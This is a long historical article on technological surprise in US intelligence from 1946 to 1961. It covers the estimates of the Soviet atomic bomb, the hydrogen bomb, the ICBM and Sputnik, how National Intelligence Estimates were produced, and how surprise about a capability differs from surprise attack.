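# Technological surprise in intelligence history, from the Soviet atomic bomb to Sputnik

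## The Soviet weapons programmes and how Washington estimated them

In intelligence, technological surprise means misjudging what a rival can build, when it will have it, or what it will do with it, in a way that upsets existing plans. The United States faced this problem repeatedly between 1946 and 1961, as a secretive Soviet Union developed atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and a satellite. American intelligence agencies had to estimate when each would be ready, usually before anyone in Washington had seen the hardware. They expected the atomic bomb years later than it came. They foresaw the satellite, though the public did not. They then greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

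| Milestone | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | 29 August 1949 | 16 July 1945 |
| Layered hydrogen device | 12 August 1953 | No test of the same design; first boosted bomb, May 1951 |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | 22 November 1955 | 1 November 1952 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flight | 21 August 1957, announced 26 August | 28 November 1958 (first full-range Atlas flight) |
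| Satellite | 4 October 1957 (Sputnik) | 31 January 1958 (Explorer 1) |

The United States led the Soviet Union by about four years on the atomic bomb and three on the two-stage hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union was first with the missile, by fifteen months, and with the satellite, by four months. These intervals are between first tests, which can precede an operational capability, meaning weapons deployed and ready for use, by years. The hydrogen device the United States tested in 1952, for example, was far too heavy for any aircraft to carry.

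### Bombs and rockets

An atomic bomb draws its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which hit further nuclei. An explosion needs this chain reaction to multiply within about a millionth of a second, and natural uranium cannot sustain a reaction that fast. Some 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, and only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which splits readily. A bomb-maker can enrich the uranium by separating uranium-235 from the chemically identical uranium-238 in very large plants, or run a reactor on natural uranium, which turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium chemically. Plutonium also splits readily.

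Either way, the work starts with uranium ore. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the CIA historian Donald Steury (2005) calls ore the obvious starting point for judging Soviet atomic prospects, since geology seemed to make it measurable.

Fusion, by contrast, joins light nuclei, usually those of heavy forms of hydrogen. Because these nuclei repel one another, they fuse only at tens of millions of degrees, so a fusion weapon needs a fission bomb to supply the heat. Fusion releases energy and neutrons fast enough to split even uranium-238, so a modest amount of fusion fuel can raise the yield of a fission bomb considerably. In the layered design, shells of fusion fuel and uranium surround a fission core. The Soviet device of August 1953 had a yield of roughly 400 kilotons (equivalent to 400,000 tons of TNT), according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen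 Bomb Program* (2014). An American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe studied the radioactive debris and concluded that fusion had supplied no more than 20 per cent of that energy. The size of such a bomb is limited because ordinary explosives must compress the whole ball, and a larger ball soon becomes too heavy to compress or carry. A two-stage bomb avoids this limit by keeping the fission bomb separate from the main fusion fuel. Radiation from the fission explosion compresses and ignites the second stage, which designers can make large enough to yield many megatons (millions of tons of TNT).

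The rocket side of the story has its own piece of arithmetic. In May 1946 engineers at an American aircraft maker worked it out for the Air Forces in the Douglas Aircraft Company's *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946). An object moving at about 17,000 miles an hour above the atmosphere, they explained, will circle the earth every hour and a half, its tendency to fly outward just balancing the pull of gravity. The difficulty lies in reaching that speed. Leaving aside gravity and air resistance, a rocket gains

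speed gained = exhaust speed × ln (starting weight ÷ weight after burning its fuel)

and the logarithm is unforgiving. Each of the four stages in the study's alcohol-fuelled design burned 60 per cent of the weight it started with, and so added about 0.92 times the exhaust speed. Four of them in succession, each dropping away when empty, added about 3.7 times. A single rocket would have to start at 39 times its final weight to do as well. That leaves less than 3 per cent for everything except fuel, and the engineers put the structure alone at 16 per cent. Hence the stages, and hence the proportions of the result: 233,669 pounds on the launch pad for 500 pounds in orbit.

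A warhead aimed at a target 5,500 nautical miles away needs roughly nine-tenths of orbital speed. A rocket that can throw a heavy warhead that far can therefore put a satellite into orbit with a lighter load or an extra stage. The Douglas engineers had already noted that later versions of their spaceship could serve as long-range missiles. A warhead must also survive the heat of re-entry and come down near its target, so a satellite is stronger evidence of a powerful rocket than of a finished weapon.

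American analysts found it hard to tell the Soviet missile and satellite programmes apart. Drawing on declassified records, David (2020) reports in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* that when a radar tracked two-stage vehicles in May 1957, analysts thought the flights were testing parts for either an ICBM or a satellite launcher but could not tell which. That November, analysts used the announced weight of the second Sputnik to calculate that its rocket could carry a 2,000-pound warhead 5,500 nautical miles.

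### Who made the estimates

An estimate is a written intelligence judgment about something that nobody can know directly. From 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) was responsible for producing them, and it became part of the Central Intelligence Agency when Congress created the CIA in 1947. ORE was to combine the findings of the Army, Navy, Air Force and State Department intelligence services into one national view, so that scattered clues would not go unconnected as they had before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. A small Nuclear Energy Group of physicists and engineers, many of whom had done intelligence work for the wartime American bomb project, handled atomic matters.

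ORE closed in 1950 after investigators had repeatedly condemned its work. Steury puts the missed atomic bomb first among the specific complaints. But responsibility for atomic intelligence had already moved to the Office of Scientific Intelligence (OSI), which the CIA set up on 31 December 1948. According to the CIA's *Office of Scientific Intelligence*, OSI combined ORE's scientific branch with the Nuclear Energy Group, by then part of the Office of Special Operations. The last atomic report before the Soviet test, dated August 1949, carries OSI's serial number. The two offices overlapped for nearly two years, so blame for the atomic estimate does not belong clearly to either.

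OSI then spent years fighting the armed services over who should judge Soviet weapons, according to the CIA's own overview of the office. In October 1949, a month after President Truman announced the Soviet test, the Director of Central Intelligence formed a Scientific Intelligence Committee under a CIA chairman, with authority over all weapons research up to the start of mass production. The services wanted to leave basic science to the CIA and keep weapons for themselves. They largely won in August 1952, when a new directive dissolved the committee and gave the Defense Department's agencies primary responsibility for weapons. Atomic energy remained shared, under a Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee drawn from several agencies.

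Missile intelligence had no equivalent body until the Guided Missile Intelligence Committee was formed in January 1956, less than two years before the first Soviet ICBM flew. The committee resulted from a dispute within a 1955 survey group. The group's members all agreed that intelligence collection on Soviet missiles was inadequate, but the military and civilian members disagreed over how to organise it better.

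### How an estimate was drafted and agreed

General Walter Bedell Smith, who became Director of Central Intelligence in October 1950, replaced ORE's procedure with the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). He gave the work to a new Office of National Estimates, which had a small professional staff and a Board of senior people. The Board's members were historians, an economist, a lawyer, a general and an admiral, and they had no administrative duties.

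Requests for estimates often came from the staff of the National Security Council, the President's committee on foreign and military policy. The heads of the intelligence agencies, sitting as the Intelligence Advisory Committee, decided whether to accept each request. The Board then wrote terms of reference, a list of questions the paper had to answer even if no one had the relevant facts, and the agencies sent written contributions. The Board's staff wrote a draft, the Board revised it, and representatives of every agency reviewed it paragraph by paragraph. The agency heads then met to approve the text. An ordinary paper took six to eight weeks, and a major one on Soviet forces took six to eight months. During the Suez crisis of November 1956, however, one officer wrote an estimate in about half an hour and the committee approved it around midnight.

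The Director had the final say over the finished paper. The other agencies could not outvote him even together, but any of them could record a dissent in a footnote, so the main text did not have to be limited to what everyone could accept. These footnotes need to be read with some care because a dissenting agency could have a stake in the question. In the late 1950s, for example, Air Force intelligence disputed the view that the Soviet Union would add only modestly to its heavy jet bombers, while the Air Force was asking for a large bomber fleet of its own.

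The joint atomic committee, by contrast, drafted the atomic estimates itself, in language meant for scientists, and until 1955 they reached the agency heads with little or no scrutiny from the Board. In 1953 the next Director, Allen Dulles, ordered the committee to let the Board edit the summary, the part that busy readers would read, but the committee's chairman refused.

Wording caused trouble in estimates on every subject. In March 1951 a paper on Yugoslavia called an attack "a serious possibility", and Sherman Kent, later the Board's long-serving chairman, began to wonder how readers understood the phrase. He asked his colleagues, who had all approved it, what odds they had meant. One had meant 80 to 20 in favour of an attack, another 20 to 80, and the rest something in between. Kent tried to tie words such as "probable" to fixed ranges of odds, but had only partial success, so readers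 of these papers often have to guess how much confidence a phrase was meant to convey.

### What could be seen from outside

At first, Washington knew very little about the Soviet weapons programmes. The Soviet police state restricted travel and contact with foreigners, and the interior ministry controlled the atomic plants, which lay deep inside the country. By March 1948, CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out. Analysts relied on analogy instead. An American memorandum of October 1949 on Soviet air-to-air missiles, for example, simply extrapolated from what German engineers had been working on during the war.

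Germans were also the best witnesses. The Soviet authorities had taken German specialists east to work on uranium and rockets, and American and British interrogators questioned those who came back. David finds that refugees and returning Germans were the only source on missiles until the early 1950s. They could describe the projects they had worked on, but none of these became an operational weapon. Soviet engineers ran a separate missile programme that was closed to Germans.

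Technical collection from outside Soviet borders gave Washington a wider view of the missile programme. From October 1953, listening posts in Turkey and elsewhere picked up radio traffic about missile tests at Kapustin Yar, a range near Stalingrad. A radar at Diyarbakir in Turkey began tracking the missiles in 1955, and in 1956 it tracked at least 22, most of which flew between 480 and 740 nautical miles. Radio intercepts also revealed new construction at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, the future launch site of the ICBM and of Sputnik. American and British aircraft, however, had flown over Soviet territory for years without photographing a single missile installation.

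The U-2, a reconnaissance aircraft that flew higher than any before it, made its first four flights over the Soviet Union between 4 and 10 July 1956. President Eisenhower considered such flights highly provocative and allowed few of them. The U-2 first photographed a missile site on 20 June 1957 and took its first good pictures of Tyuratam on 28 August, a week after the ICBM flight. American agencies could not detect a launch from Tyuratam and learned of that flight from the Soviet news agency. Regular coverage began only with photographic satellites in 1960.

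### Capability, intention and warning

Estimators separated what a state is able to do from what it has decided to do, a distinction they borrowed from military intelligence. In *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, a paper for his fellow CIA estimators, Abbot Smith defined capabilities as courses of action within a foreign nation's power that would affect American security if carried out. He observed that Britain certainly had the capability to conquer Iceland, but an estimator could leave this out because it would serve no British aim, which is a judgment about intention. Smith thought that judging capabilities could be taught and refined, whereas judging intentions rested partly on luck. He also warned against ruling things out because of national character, since few people had expected the Yugoslav leader Tito to turn against Stalin.

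The two also leave different evidence. The CIA's 1957 NIE *Probable Intelligence Warning of Soviet Attack on the US* judged that intelligence could best gather evidence of physical preparations. The agencies would probably notice Soviet forces moving to high readiness, but those forces might be preparing to attack, to threaten, to deter, or to retaliate if struck. The agencies did not expect ever to report a clear intention to attack unless they had a spy at the top of the Soviet government.

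Strategic warning is notice that an event is likely within some period, while tactical warning gives the specific time or place. Jack Davis's *Strategic Warning* (2003), a paper for the CIA's school of analysis, ties the first to decisions about general preparedness and the second to stopping or blunting a particular attack, and applies both to new weapons as well as to attacks. Some months before Sputnik, analysts who had followed the building work at Tyuratam gave correct strategic warning when they wrote that the Soviet Union might test an ICBM or orbit a satellite within a year. A week after Sputnik, fresh intercepts suggested that a second satellite launch was imminent, but this attempt at tactical warning was early, as the second Sputnik went up about three weeks later, on 3 November.

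## How surprise about a capability differs from surprise attack

The analysts who followed the construction at Tyuratam in 1957 wanted to know when a rocket would be ready, while officials who feared another Pearl Harbor wanted to know whether the Soviet Union would strike, and on what day. The same agencies worked on both questions, and in 1955 a panel of scientists advising Eisenhower covered both in one report. There is a good case for treating them as separate problems, because they seem to call for different evidence and different preparations. But much of the literature on surprise treats new weapons as a form of surprise attack, and several famous episodes are hard to assign to either category.

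### What counts as technological surprise

In "Technological Surprise in War" (1987), Michael Handel defined technological surprise as a one-sided advantage gained in war by introducing a new weapon, or by using a known weapon in a new way, when the enemy either does not know of it or has no countermeasure ready. An enemy who knows about a weapon can therefore still be surprised if he lacks the time to prepare for it. Handel was writing about battlefields, so his definition, read literally, excludes the Soviet bomb and missile, which nobody used in war.

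Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, define surprise without reference to the battlefield. They define a strategic technological surprise as a development in technology that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. It may concern the technology's first appearance, timing, uses, spread or consequences, and it does not require an enemy. It must surprise policymakers, and Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that policymakers therefore have some discretion over what counts, since their own reaction is part of the test. The definition is awkward because including a major response makes it difficult to ask whether the response was larger than the surprise deserved, which is a natural question about Sputnik.

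Handel's definition also covers only weapons that do more than the victim expected. Tracy (2026), in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, counts disappointments as well. He compared what analysts had expected of four Russian missiles and bombs with how the weapons performed in Ukraine, and found that none matched expectations. Some did better and some did worse. The missile gap was a very large disappointment of this kind, since the Soviet Union turned out to have far fewer ICBMs than Americans had feared.

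### Four types

Participants in the symposium behind the National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter* (2009) quickly found that "technology surprise" had no standard definition. The sponsor, the Defense Intelligence Agency's Defense Warning Office, offered them four types. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of US Army research, adopted the same four with new examples. The Soviet cases fit these types roughly as follows.

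| Type | What happens | Examples from the National Academies | Soviet cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | A major discovery in science or engineering | Stealth aircraft | None |
| Revealed secret | Hidden progress comes to light | Soviet biological weapons; the British machine that broke the Enigma cipher | First atomic test; layered hydrogen device |
| Early arrival | A rival advances faster than expected | North Korea's nuclear programme; British radar in 1940 | First atomic test; Sputnik, for the public |
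| New use | Someone finds a new role for available technology | Airliners as weapons on 11 September 2001; German tank divisions in 1940 | Sputnik, in part |

None of the Soviet achievements was a breakthrough in this sense, because American scientists and engineers already understood the principles.

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 counts as both an early arrival and a revealed secret. It came about four years before mid-1953, the most probable date given in a July 1948 memorandum. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite that memorandum but overstate the error as five years or more. The test was also a revealed secret because Moscow said nothing about it until Truman did. The classification matters because a revealed secret suggests poor collection, while an early arrival suggests poor judgment about how fast a rival could work. Kim's *Modern Technology and Military Technological Surprise* omits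 revealed secrets and lists only breakthroughs, rapid fielding of known technology and new uses. This approach has some merit, since secrecy explains why a weapon seems to arrive early and is not really a separate action by a rival.

Sputnik is harder to classify because it fits more than one type. It came earlier than the American public expected, but about when analysts expected it. It was also a new use of a missile, which served as its launch rocket. Langan Riekhof and Lin classify it as unexpected behaviour, along with the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's 2025 model, because a country Americans thought backward got there first. The missile gap fits none of the four types, because they all describe a rival who does more than expected.

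The list is also odd in that its leading example of a new use is the attack of 11 September 2001, which Langan Riekhof and Lin, like most people, treat as a surprise attack.

### The object and the time scale

The victim of a surprise about a capability usually makes a different mistake from the victim of a surprise attack. In 1949 American estimators misjudged the state of Soviet science and industry, and the Soviet atomic test upset American plans even though Moscow had not decided to attack. A government that suffers a surprise attack has often known the opposing forces fairly well but missed the decision to use them. Finkel (2011), in *On Flexibility*, a book about how armies recover from surprise, holds that technological surprise depends less than any other kind on reading the enemy's intentions.

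Finkel also describes two older classifications that instead treat new weapons as one element of an attack. Efraim Kam divides surprise into the fact of an attack, its timing, its place and its method, and Barton Whaley lists intention, time, place, strength and style. Both put new weapons in the last category. Kam's example is the torpedo, unknown to the Americans, that Japanese aircraft used at Pearl Harbor.

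A surprise attack can also succeed because the victim misjudged a capability. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of Hamas's invasion plan at least a year before the attack of 7 October 2023. According to the political scientist James Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, officials dismissed the plan because they thought Hamas could not carry it out. Days before the attack, they thought Hamas could breach the border barrier in a few places at most. About 4,000 raiders took part, and they broke through in about 30 places. This case makes the two kinds of surprise harder to separate, but the misjudgment was unusual. The officials had assumed that the Israeli army would be alert, and they were right about what Hamas could do against an alert army. Hamas's capability depended on whether Israel was ready, whereas an atomic bomb works just as well against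 people who expect it.

The time scales also differ. Analysts of foreign technology at the 2009 National Academies symposium tended to look 10 to 15 years ahead, although they felt most of their resources went to the next five. A major new weapon system took around 20 years to procure. An error of a year is small on that scale, but a warning of attack that is off by a week may be worthless.

In wartime, though, a new weapon can hit an army as suddenly as an invasion. Kott (2018), in *Technological Surprise and Resilience in Military Systems*, writes that German crews used 88-millimetre anti-aircraft guns against British tanks in North Africa in 1941, and that the British did not know this for several months. When Afghan guerrillas began firing Stinger missiles at Soviet helicopters in 1986, Soviet forces needed about 18 months to adapt. In both cases, the first attacks came without warning,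 and only the recovery was slow.

The advantage from a surprise attack usually runs out sooner than the advantage from a surprise capability. Wirtz notes in *Theory of Surprise* that the first Japanese aircraft over Pearl Harbor apparently suffered few casualties. By the time the second wave left some two hours later, Japan had lost 29 aircraft.

Participants in the 2009 symposium drew up a sequence that covers both problems. Someone develops a technology, an adversary decides on a hostile act, the adversary uses the technology, and the target discovers its use. A government suffers technological surprise if it misses the development and surprise attack if it misses the decision, and it can easily miss both.

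### Traces and deception

Evidence of a weapons programme tends to last longer than evidence of preparations for an attack, so analysts can go back and look again. A weapons programme needs mines, factories, laboratories and test ranges, which are large and hard to move. Preparations for an attack include activities such as moving troops out of barracks and fuelling aircraft, most of which also happen in exercises.

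Intelligence services that receive evidence of a new capability still have to believe it. In November 1939 British intelligence received an anonymous document, the Oslo report, that described two kinds of German radar, work on large rockets and an experimental station at Peenemünde. The report proved largely correct, but R. V. Jones, who worked on scientific intelligence in wartime Britain, recalls in the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence* that many people thought the Germans had planted it, because it covered more than any one man could have known.

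New weapons can also remove the signs of a coming attack, because a missile force that stands ready doesn't have to assemble first, as an invading army does. According to the foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, technological advances appear to have greatly improved the prospects of winning decisive results with little warning. The Soviet ICBM was such an advance. Once it existed, the number of missiles ready to fire was evidence about both Soviet capability and the danger of sudden attack. *"Sputnik-like" Events* (Lehman, 2016), a study of the US response to the satellite, traces a 1958 international conference on surprise attack to the alarm that followed the launch.

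A state planning a surprise attack hides the plan so that its victim will relax, but a state building weapons may either hide them or boast about them. Handel, whose account Finkel summarises, gave the Soviet Union before 1941 as an example of concealed strength. His examples of exaggerated strength were Hitler and Mussolini in the 1930s and the Soviet bomber and missile gaps. In *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, the strategist Bernard Brodie distinguished military displays that convey intent from those that convey capability. He thought displays of capability generally avoid the political risks of displays of intent, and that governments are strongly tempted to use them to show off new weapons.

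Boasting has drawbacks because rivals respond to it. Thomas Schelling, whom Finkel quotes, thought Soviet leaders should have seen in 1957 that their own weapons programmes and publicity would strongly influence what forces they needed in the mid-1960s.

Concealing a capability can be a step towards an attack. Israel before 1967 is another of Handel's examples of hidden strength, and it opened the war that year by destroying the Egyptian air force in a surprise raid. Exaggeration is different, because a state that plans a surprise attack has no reason to advertise it, although other states may bluff about going to war. Analysts of a rival's weapons must therefore allow for both hidden programmes and displays that exaggerate the rival's strength.

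### Remedy and harm

A government that expects an attack can put its forces on alert, disperse its aircraft and call up reserves. It cannot keep this up for years, and an alert does little about a rival's invention. Research and backup options are more useful for dealing with an invention. Lehman argues that the United States could answer Sputnik so quickly with its own satellite only because the Army had kept its rocket available after Washington chose the Navy's.

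Research has limits as a remedy. In its 2026 study, the National Academies committee considered research particularly suited to breakthroughs and early arrivals, which leaves revealed secrets and new uses to other means. Kott notes that even the wealthiest country cannot investigate every weapon an enemy might build. He would spend money on the ability to recover, which he thinks depends on flexible procedures, junior officers who act on their own initiative, and a wide mix of skills and equipment. He also worries that leaders with tight budgets will use this argument as an excuse to neglect everything else. An army that can recover from a new weapon is probably also better at recovering from a sudden attack, so this remedy applies to both problems.

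Governments often respond to warnings of both kinds of surprise in similar ways. The political scientist Richard Betts studied the sudden attacks that opened the major wars of the mid-twentieth century. In "Surprise Despite Warning" (1980), he argued that the victims generally had some warning, but their leaders disbelieved it or reacted too slowly. They had reasons to hesitate, because mobilising is expensive, may provoke the enemy and looks foolish after a false alarm. Before Sputnik, the US government likewise had strategic warning but did little to prepare the public. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that policymakers may suffer technological surprise after a warning that came too early or described something that seemed improbable. If Betts is right, governments should work at least as hard on their responses as on their forecasts, whichever kind of surprise they fear. Historians still dispute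 whether better analysis could have prevented the surprises of 1949 to 1961.

The two kinds of surprise seem to differ most in how they cause harm. A surprise attack does much of its damage because the victim is unready, and the same attack may fail against an alert defence. A rival's atomic bomb changes the balance of power even if everyone forecast it to the month. Lehman observes that Sputnik had profound strategic effects even though experts anticipated it and it had no immediate military use. Foresight can even add to the danger. Coe (2011) models how a state that expects another to obtain a new weapon may go to war to prevent it. When one state already has the weapon, war is more likely if the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting.

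If a weapon does its damage whether or not anyone foresaw it, surprise seems to add only the harm of preparing late, though that harm can be considerable. Kim counts a development as a technological surprise even if a military foresaw it but had too little time or preparation to meet it. New weapons also don't do damage automatically. Tracy argues that armies typically absorb them into their existing ways of fighting, although he makes an exception for nuclear weapons.

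### Chaff, Cuba and India

In the summer of 1943 British bombers over Germany began dropping bundles of tinfoil strips, which the British called Window and the Americans called chaff. Strips of the right length reflect radar waves strongly. According to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2018), German operators saw what looked like a wall and could not tell what was happening behind it. The Germans already knew the principle and had tested a similar device. The 2026 National Academies study reports that they stopped the work for fear that the British would hear of it and develop another countermeasure. Handel called this an "ostrich-like irrational policy" and held that Germany lost its air defence because of it. In his view more than one country will develop any important weapon that is feasible, so it is prudent to assume that the enemy knows as much as oneself.

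The Germans therefore understood the capability but were not ready for its use. The harm came suddenly, as in a surprise attack, and foil strips need no test range that could be photographed. The harm also depended on surprise, since Window would have achieved much less against a radar designed to resist it. Only the remedy clearly fits the pattern of technological surprise. Being on alert could not have restored the radar, so German engineers had to produce a new one, the SN-2, which was immune to Window and entered service late in 1943.

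Handel's advice to assume that a rival has whatever one could build oneself can mislead when applied generally, because it is a form of mirror-imaging, the habit of expecting others to do things as one did them. The assumption would have helped the Germans in 1943, but it would have misled anyone estimating the number of Soviet missiles around 1960.

In October 1962 Washington was surprised that Moscow dared to put missiles in Cuba, within range of the continental United States. It already knew that the Soviet Union had such missiles, but a Special National Intelligence Estimate in September had predicted that Moscow would not put them there because the risk was too great. Langan Riekhof and Lin class the episode as a surprise about a new capability, though their own explanation suggests otherwise. Wirtz connects it with what he calls Handel's risk paradox: the riskier a move appears, the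 less the victim expects it, and the less risky it becomes. Handel devised this idea to explain surprise attacks, but it also applies here, even though nobody attacked.

The rest of the Cuban case also resembles surprise attack more than the arrival of a new weapon. The Soviet Union hid the shipments, and President Kennedy had only days to respond. He used a naval blockade, military alerts and negotiation, since research could not help in that time. The harm did not depend on surprise, because the missiles would have threatened American cities just as much if the estimate had predicted them. But a correct estimate might have given Kennedy the chance to prevent their arrival.

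India's nuclear tests of May 1998 are a similar case. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the tests surprised the world, as India became the sixth country to demonstrate nuclear weapons publicly. But other governments had known since 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device it described as peaceful, that Indian scientists could build one. They did not know that a newly elected government had decided to test, or when it would do so. Indian engineers hid their preparations at the desert site from American satellites. A few weeks' notice would have been valuable, because in 1995 American diplomats with satellite pictures of similar preparations had pressed India not to test. The remedy was diplomatic pressure rather than research or a military alert. The tests altered the balance of power in the region and raised India's standing, and they would have done so even if every intelligence agency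 had predicted the date.

In Cuba and India, the rival had mastered the technology years earlier, and the surprise was what it chose to do with it. Technological surprise of that kind is hard to separate from surprise attack, except that the harm continues after the surprise is over. The two are much easier to tell apart in the late 1940s, when American estimators had to judge whether Soviet industry could produce an atomic bomb at all, and how soon. They had years to make that judgment, and the best evidence would have come from uranium mines and factories rather than troop movements.

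## The estimates of the first Soviet atomic bomb, 1946 to 1949

American analysts made their first formal estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb in October 1946, and their last one five days before the test of 29 August 1949. In between they learned a good deal about Soviet uranium, but the date they thought most likely moved further from the actual date.

### The dates

The first estimate was a single paragraph in ORE 3/1, a survey of several Soviet weapons programmes dated 31 October 1946. ORE thought that Soviet work on an atomic bomb would probably reach the production stage between 1950 and 1953. It cautioned that this was "at best educated guesswork", projected from what its analysts knew of Soviet science and industry, the Germans working for the Soviet Union, and America's own wartime project. Steury finds that later versions of the estimate became "more precise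 but less accurate".

| Date of estimate | Earliest possible date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | Not given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | Not given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

In December 1947 ORE held that nobody could estimate a probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Less than seven months later, Rear Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the Director of Central Intelligence, sent President Truman a memorandum, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which called mid-1950 the earliest date that was even "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable. He wrote that nothing received since December required a change in the argument, so the new precision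 did not come from any decisive discovery. The new information was mixed. The highest Soviet authority had reportedly been disturbed by slow progress in the summer of 1947, but geologists now thought Soviet uranium reserves were larger than ORE had assumed. Because of the geologists' revision, Hillenkoetter raised his estimate of the number of bombs to at most 20 by 1955 if the first came in 1953, and at most 50 if it came in 1950.

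The July 1949 estimate came from the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee, forerunner of the joint atomic committee of the 1950s. Its members were the CIA, the State Department, the three armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American atomic programme. In a covering note for the State Department, the official R. Gordon Arneson wrote that this was the committee's first estimate in which reliable intelligence supported what had been educated guesses. The committee had proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which slows neutrons, letting a reactor run on natural uranium. It also had evidence of a finished chemical plant that looked designed to extract plutonium.

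A plutonium extraction plant is needed only late in making a bomb, but the committee was unsure it had read the evidence correctly. It noted that the Soviet Union might have built the plant before it had any plutonium to extract, as the United States had done during the war. Declassified documents collected by Burr (2009) show that the committee kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

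Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee did better. In July 1948 it forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, although it too thought a uranium shortage was the main thing holding the programme back.

The American armed services helped set the official dates, but they seem to have had their own guesses. According to Correll (2015), a former editor of *Air Force Magazine*, the Navy predicted 1965, the Army 1960 and the Air Force 1952. He gives no source, so the exact years are doubtful. The order is more believable, because the historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, also finds that the Air Force favoured an early date and the Navy a late one. The Air Force would carry America's atomic bombs, and the Navy perhaps feared that the bombs would make it obsolete.

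Guesses outside the intelligence agencies varied even more. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, gave three different forecasts in three months of 1945, the last being 15 to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that the Soviet Union would need about five years. Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to give later dates. Unlike most of the physicists, Groves knew that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. That figure was misleading because few people had looked for uranium before the war, and there was much more to find.

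### The size of the error

Counting to the middle of each year, the most probable date was three years and ten months too late, and the earliest possible date was ten months too late. The smaller error is in one way more serious, because an earliest possible date is supposed to allow for bad luck and bad information, yet the Soviet test came before it.

When Hillenkoetter gave Truman the mid-1953 estimate in July 1948, that date was five years away. The Soviet test came less than fourteen months later, so the estimate was wrong by almost four years. Writers who speak of a five-year error may be confusing the error with the length of the forecast.

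The 1946 estimate is harder to judge, because ORE was forecasting when the Soviet Union would be producing bombs rather than when it would first test one. Burr notes that Soviet forces still had very few usable bombs at the end of 1951, and that quantity production started only in 1953. By that measure ORE was about right. Gordin thinks most forecasts of the time were vague in this way, since "having the bomb" could mean a working reactor, a first explosion or a sizeable stockpile. Such vagueness does not excuse the error in the July 1948 memorandum, because Hillenkoetter was clearly writing about the first completed bomb.

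Hillenkoetter defended the record on 17 October 1949 before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American programme for Congress. He called it an "error of a few months" and said, "I don't think we were taken by surprise." He was counting from the earliest date in the estimate, which was ten months after the Soviet test. Later in the hearing the chairman, Senator Brian McMahon, read out the intelligence committee's estimate, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chet Holifield was more sympathetic and said that nobody could order intelligence out of Russia like groceries.

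Other officials also compared the test with the earliest date in the estimates. Five days before the hearing, General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in a speech in Ohio that the explosion had come several months before the Chiefs' earliest estimates, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Soviet Atomic Explosion Will Influence Defence Plans In United States*. When the CIA corrected its assessment on 25 October, in *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), it compared the test with mid-1950 and did not mention mid-1953.

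### The American timetable

Many of the analysts had worked on the wartime American project. One of them, Lowenhaupt, later described their method in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. The Army engineers who managed the group were used to working out the shortest time a task could take and then judging how far the schedule would slip. Only the United States had built an atomic bomb, so they used the American time as the shortest.

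In the June 1947 report, the analysts judged that the Soviet Union had made too little uranium metal to run anything more than a very small pilot reactor, like the one American scientists had started on 2 December 1942. The first American bomb test followed thirty-one and a half months later. Adding that interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit".

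The Soviet Union started its first research reactor on Christmas Day 1946, but the analysts did not learn this until years later. If they had counted forward from that date by the time the United States had taken between its first reactor and its first bomb test, they would have arrived at 8 August 1949, three weeks before the Soviet test.

By 1948 the analysts believed that the pilot reactor had started in mid-to-late 1947. Lowenhaupt calls this belief crucial to their earliest date for a Soviet bomb. Adding the American interval between first reactor and first bomb to a November 1947 start gives the middle of 1950. Dating the reactor six to eleven months too late is therefore enough to explain the ten-month error in the earliest date.

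Steury thinks American experience did not offer a valid timetable, because the Soviet Union had help from spies, German scientists and published American reports, and knew that a bomb would work. The near match with the true dates suggests that the timetable was better than he thinks. Some of the match must be luck, because poorer ore and a war-damaged economy happened to roughly offset the Soviet advantages, and no analyst in 1947 could have known that they would.

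For the most probable date, the analysts assumed that the Soviet programme would slip three years behind the fastest schedule. Steury attributes this assumption mainly to the belief that a lack of uranium and Western export controls were slowing the work. In March 1948, for instance, the analysts judged that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they could not get laboratory equipment.

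### Ore and calcium

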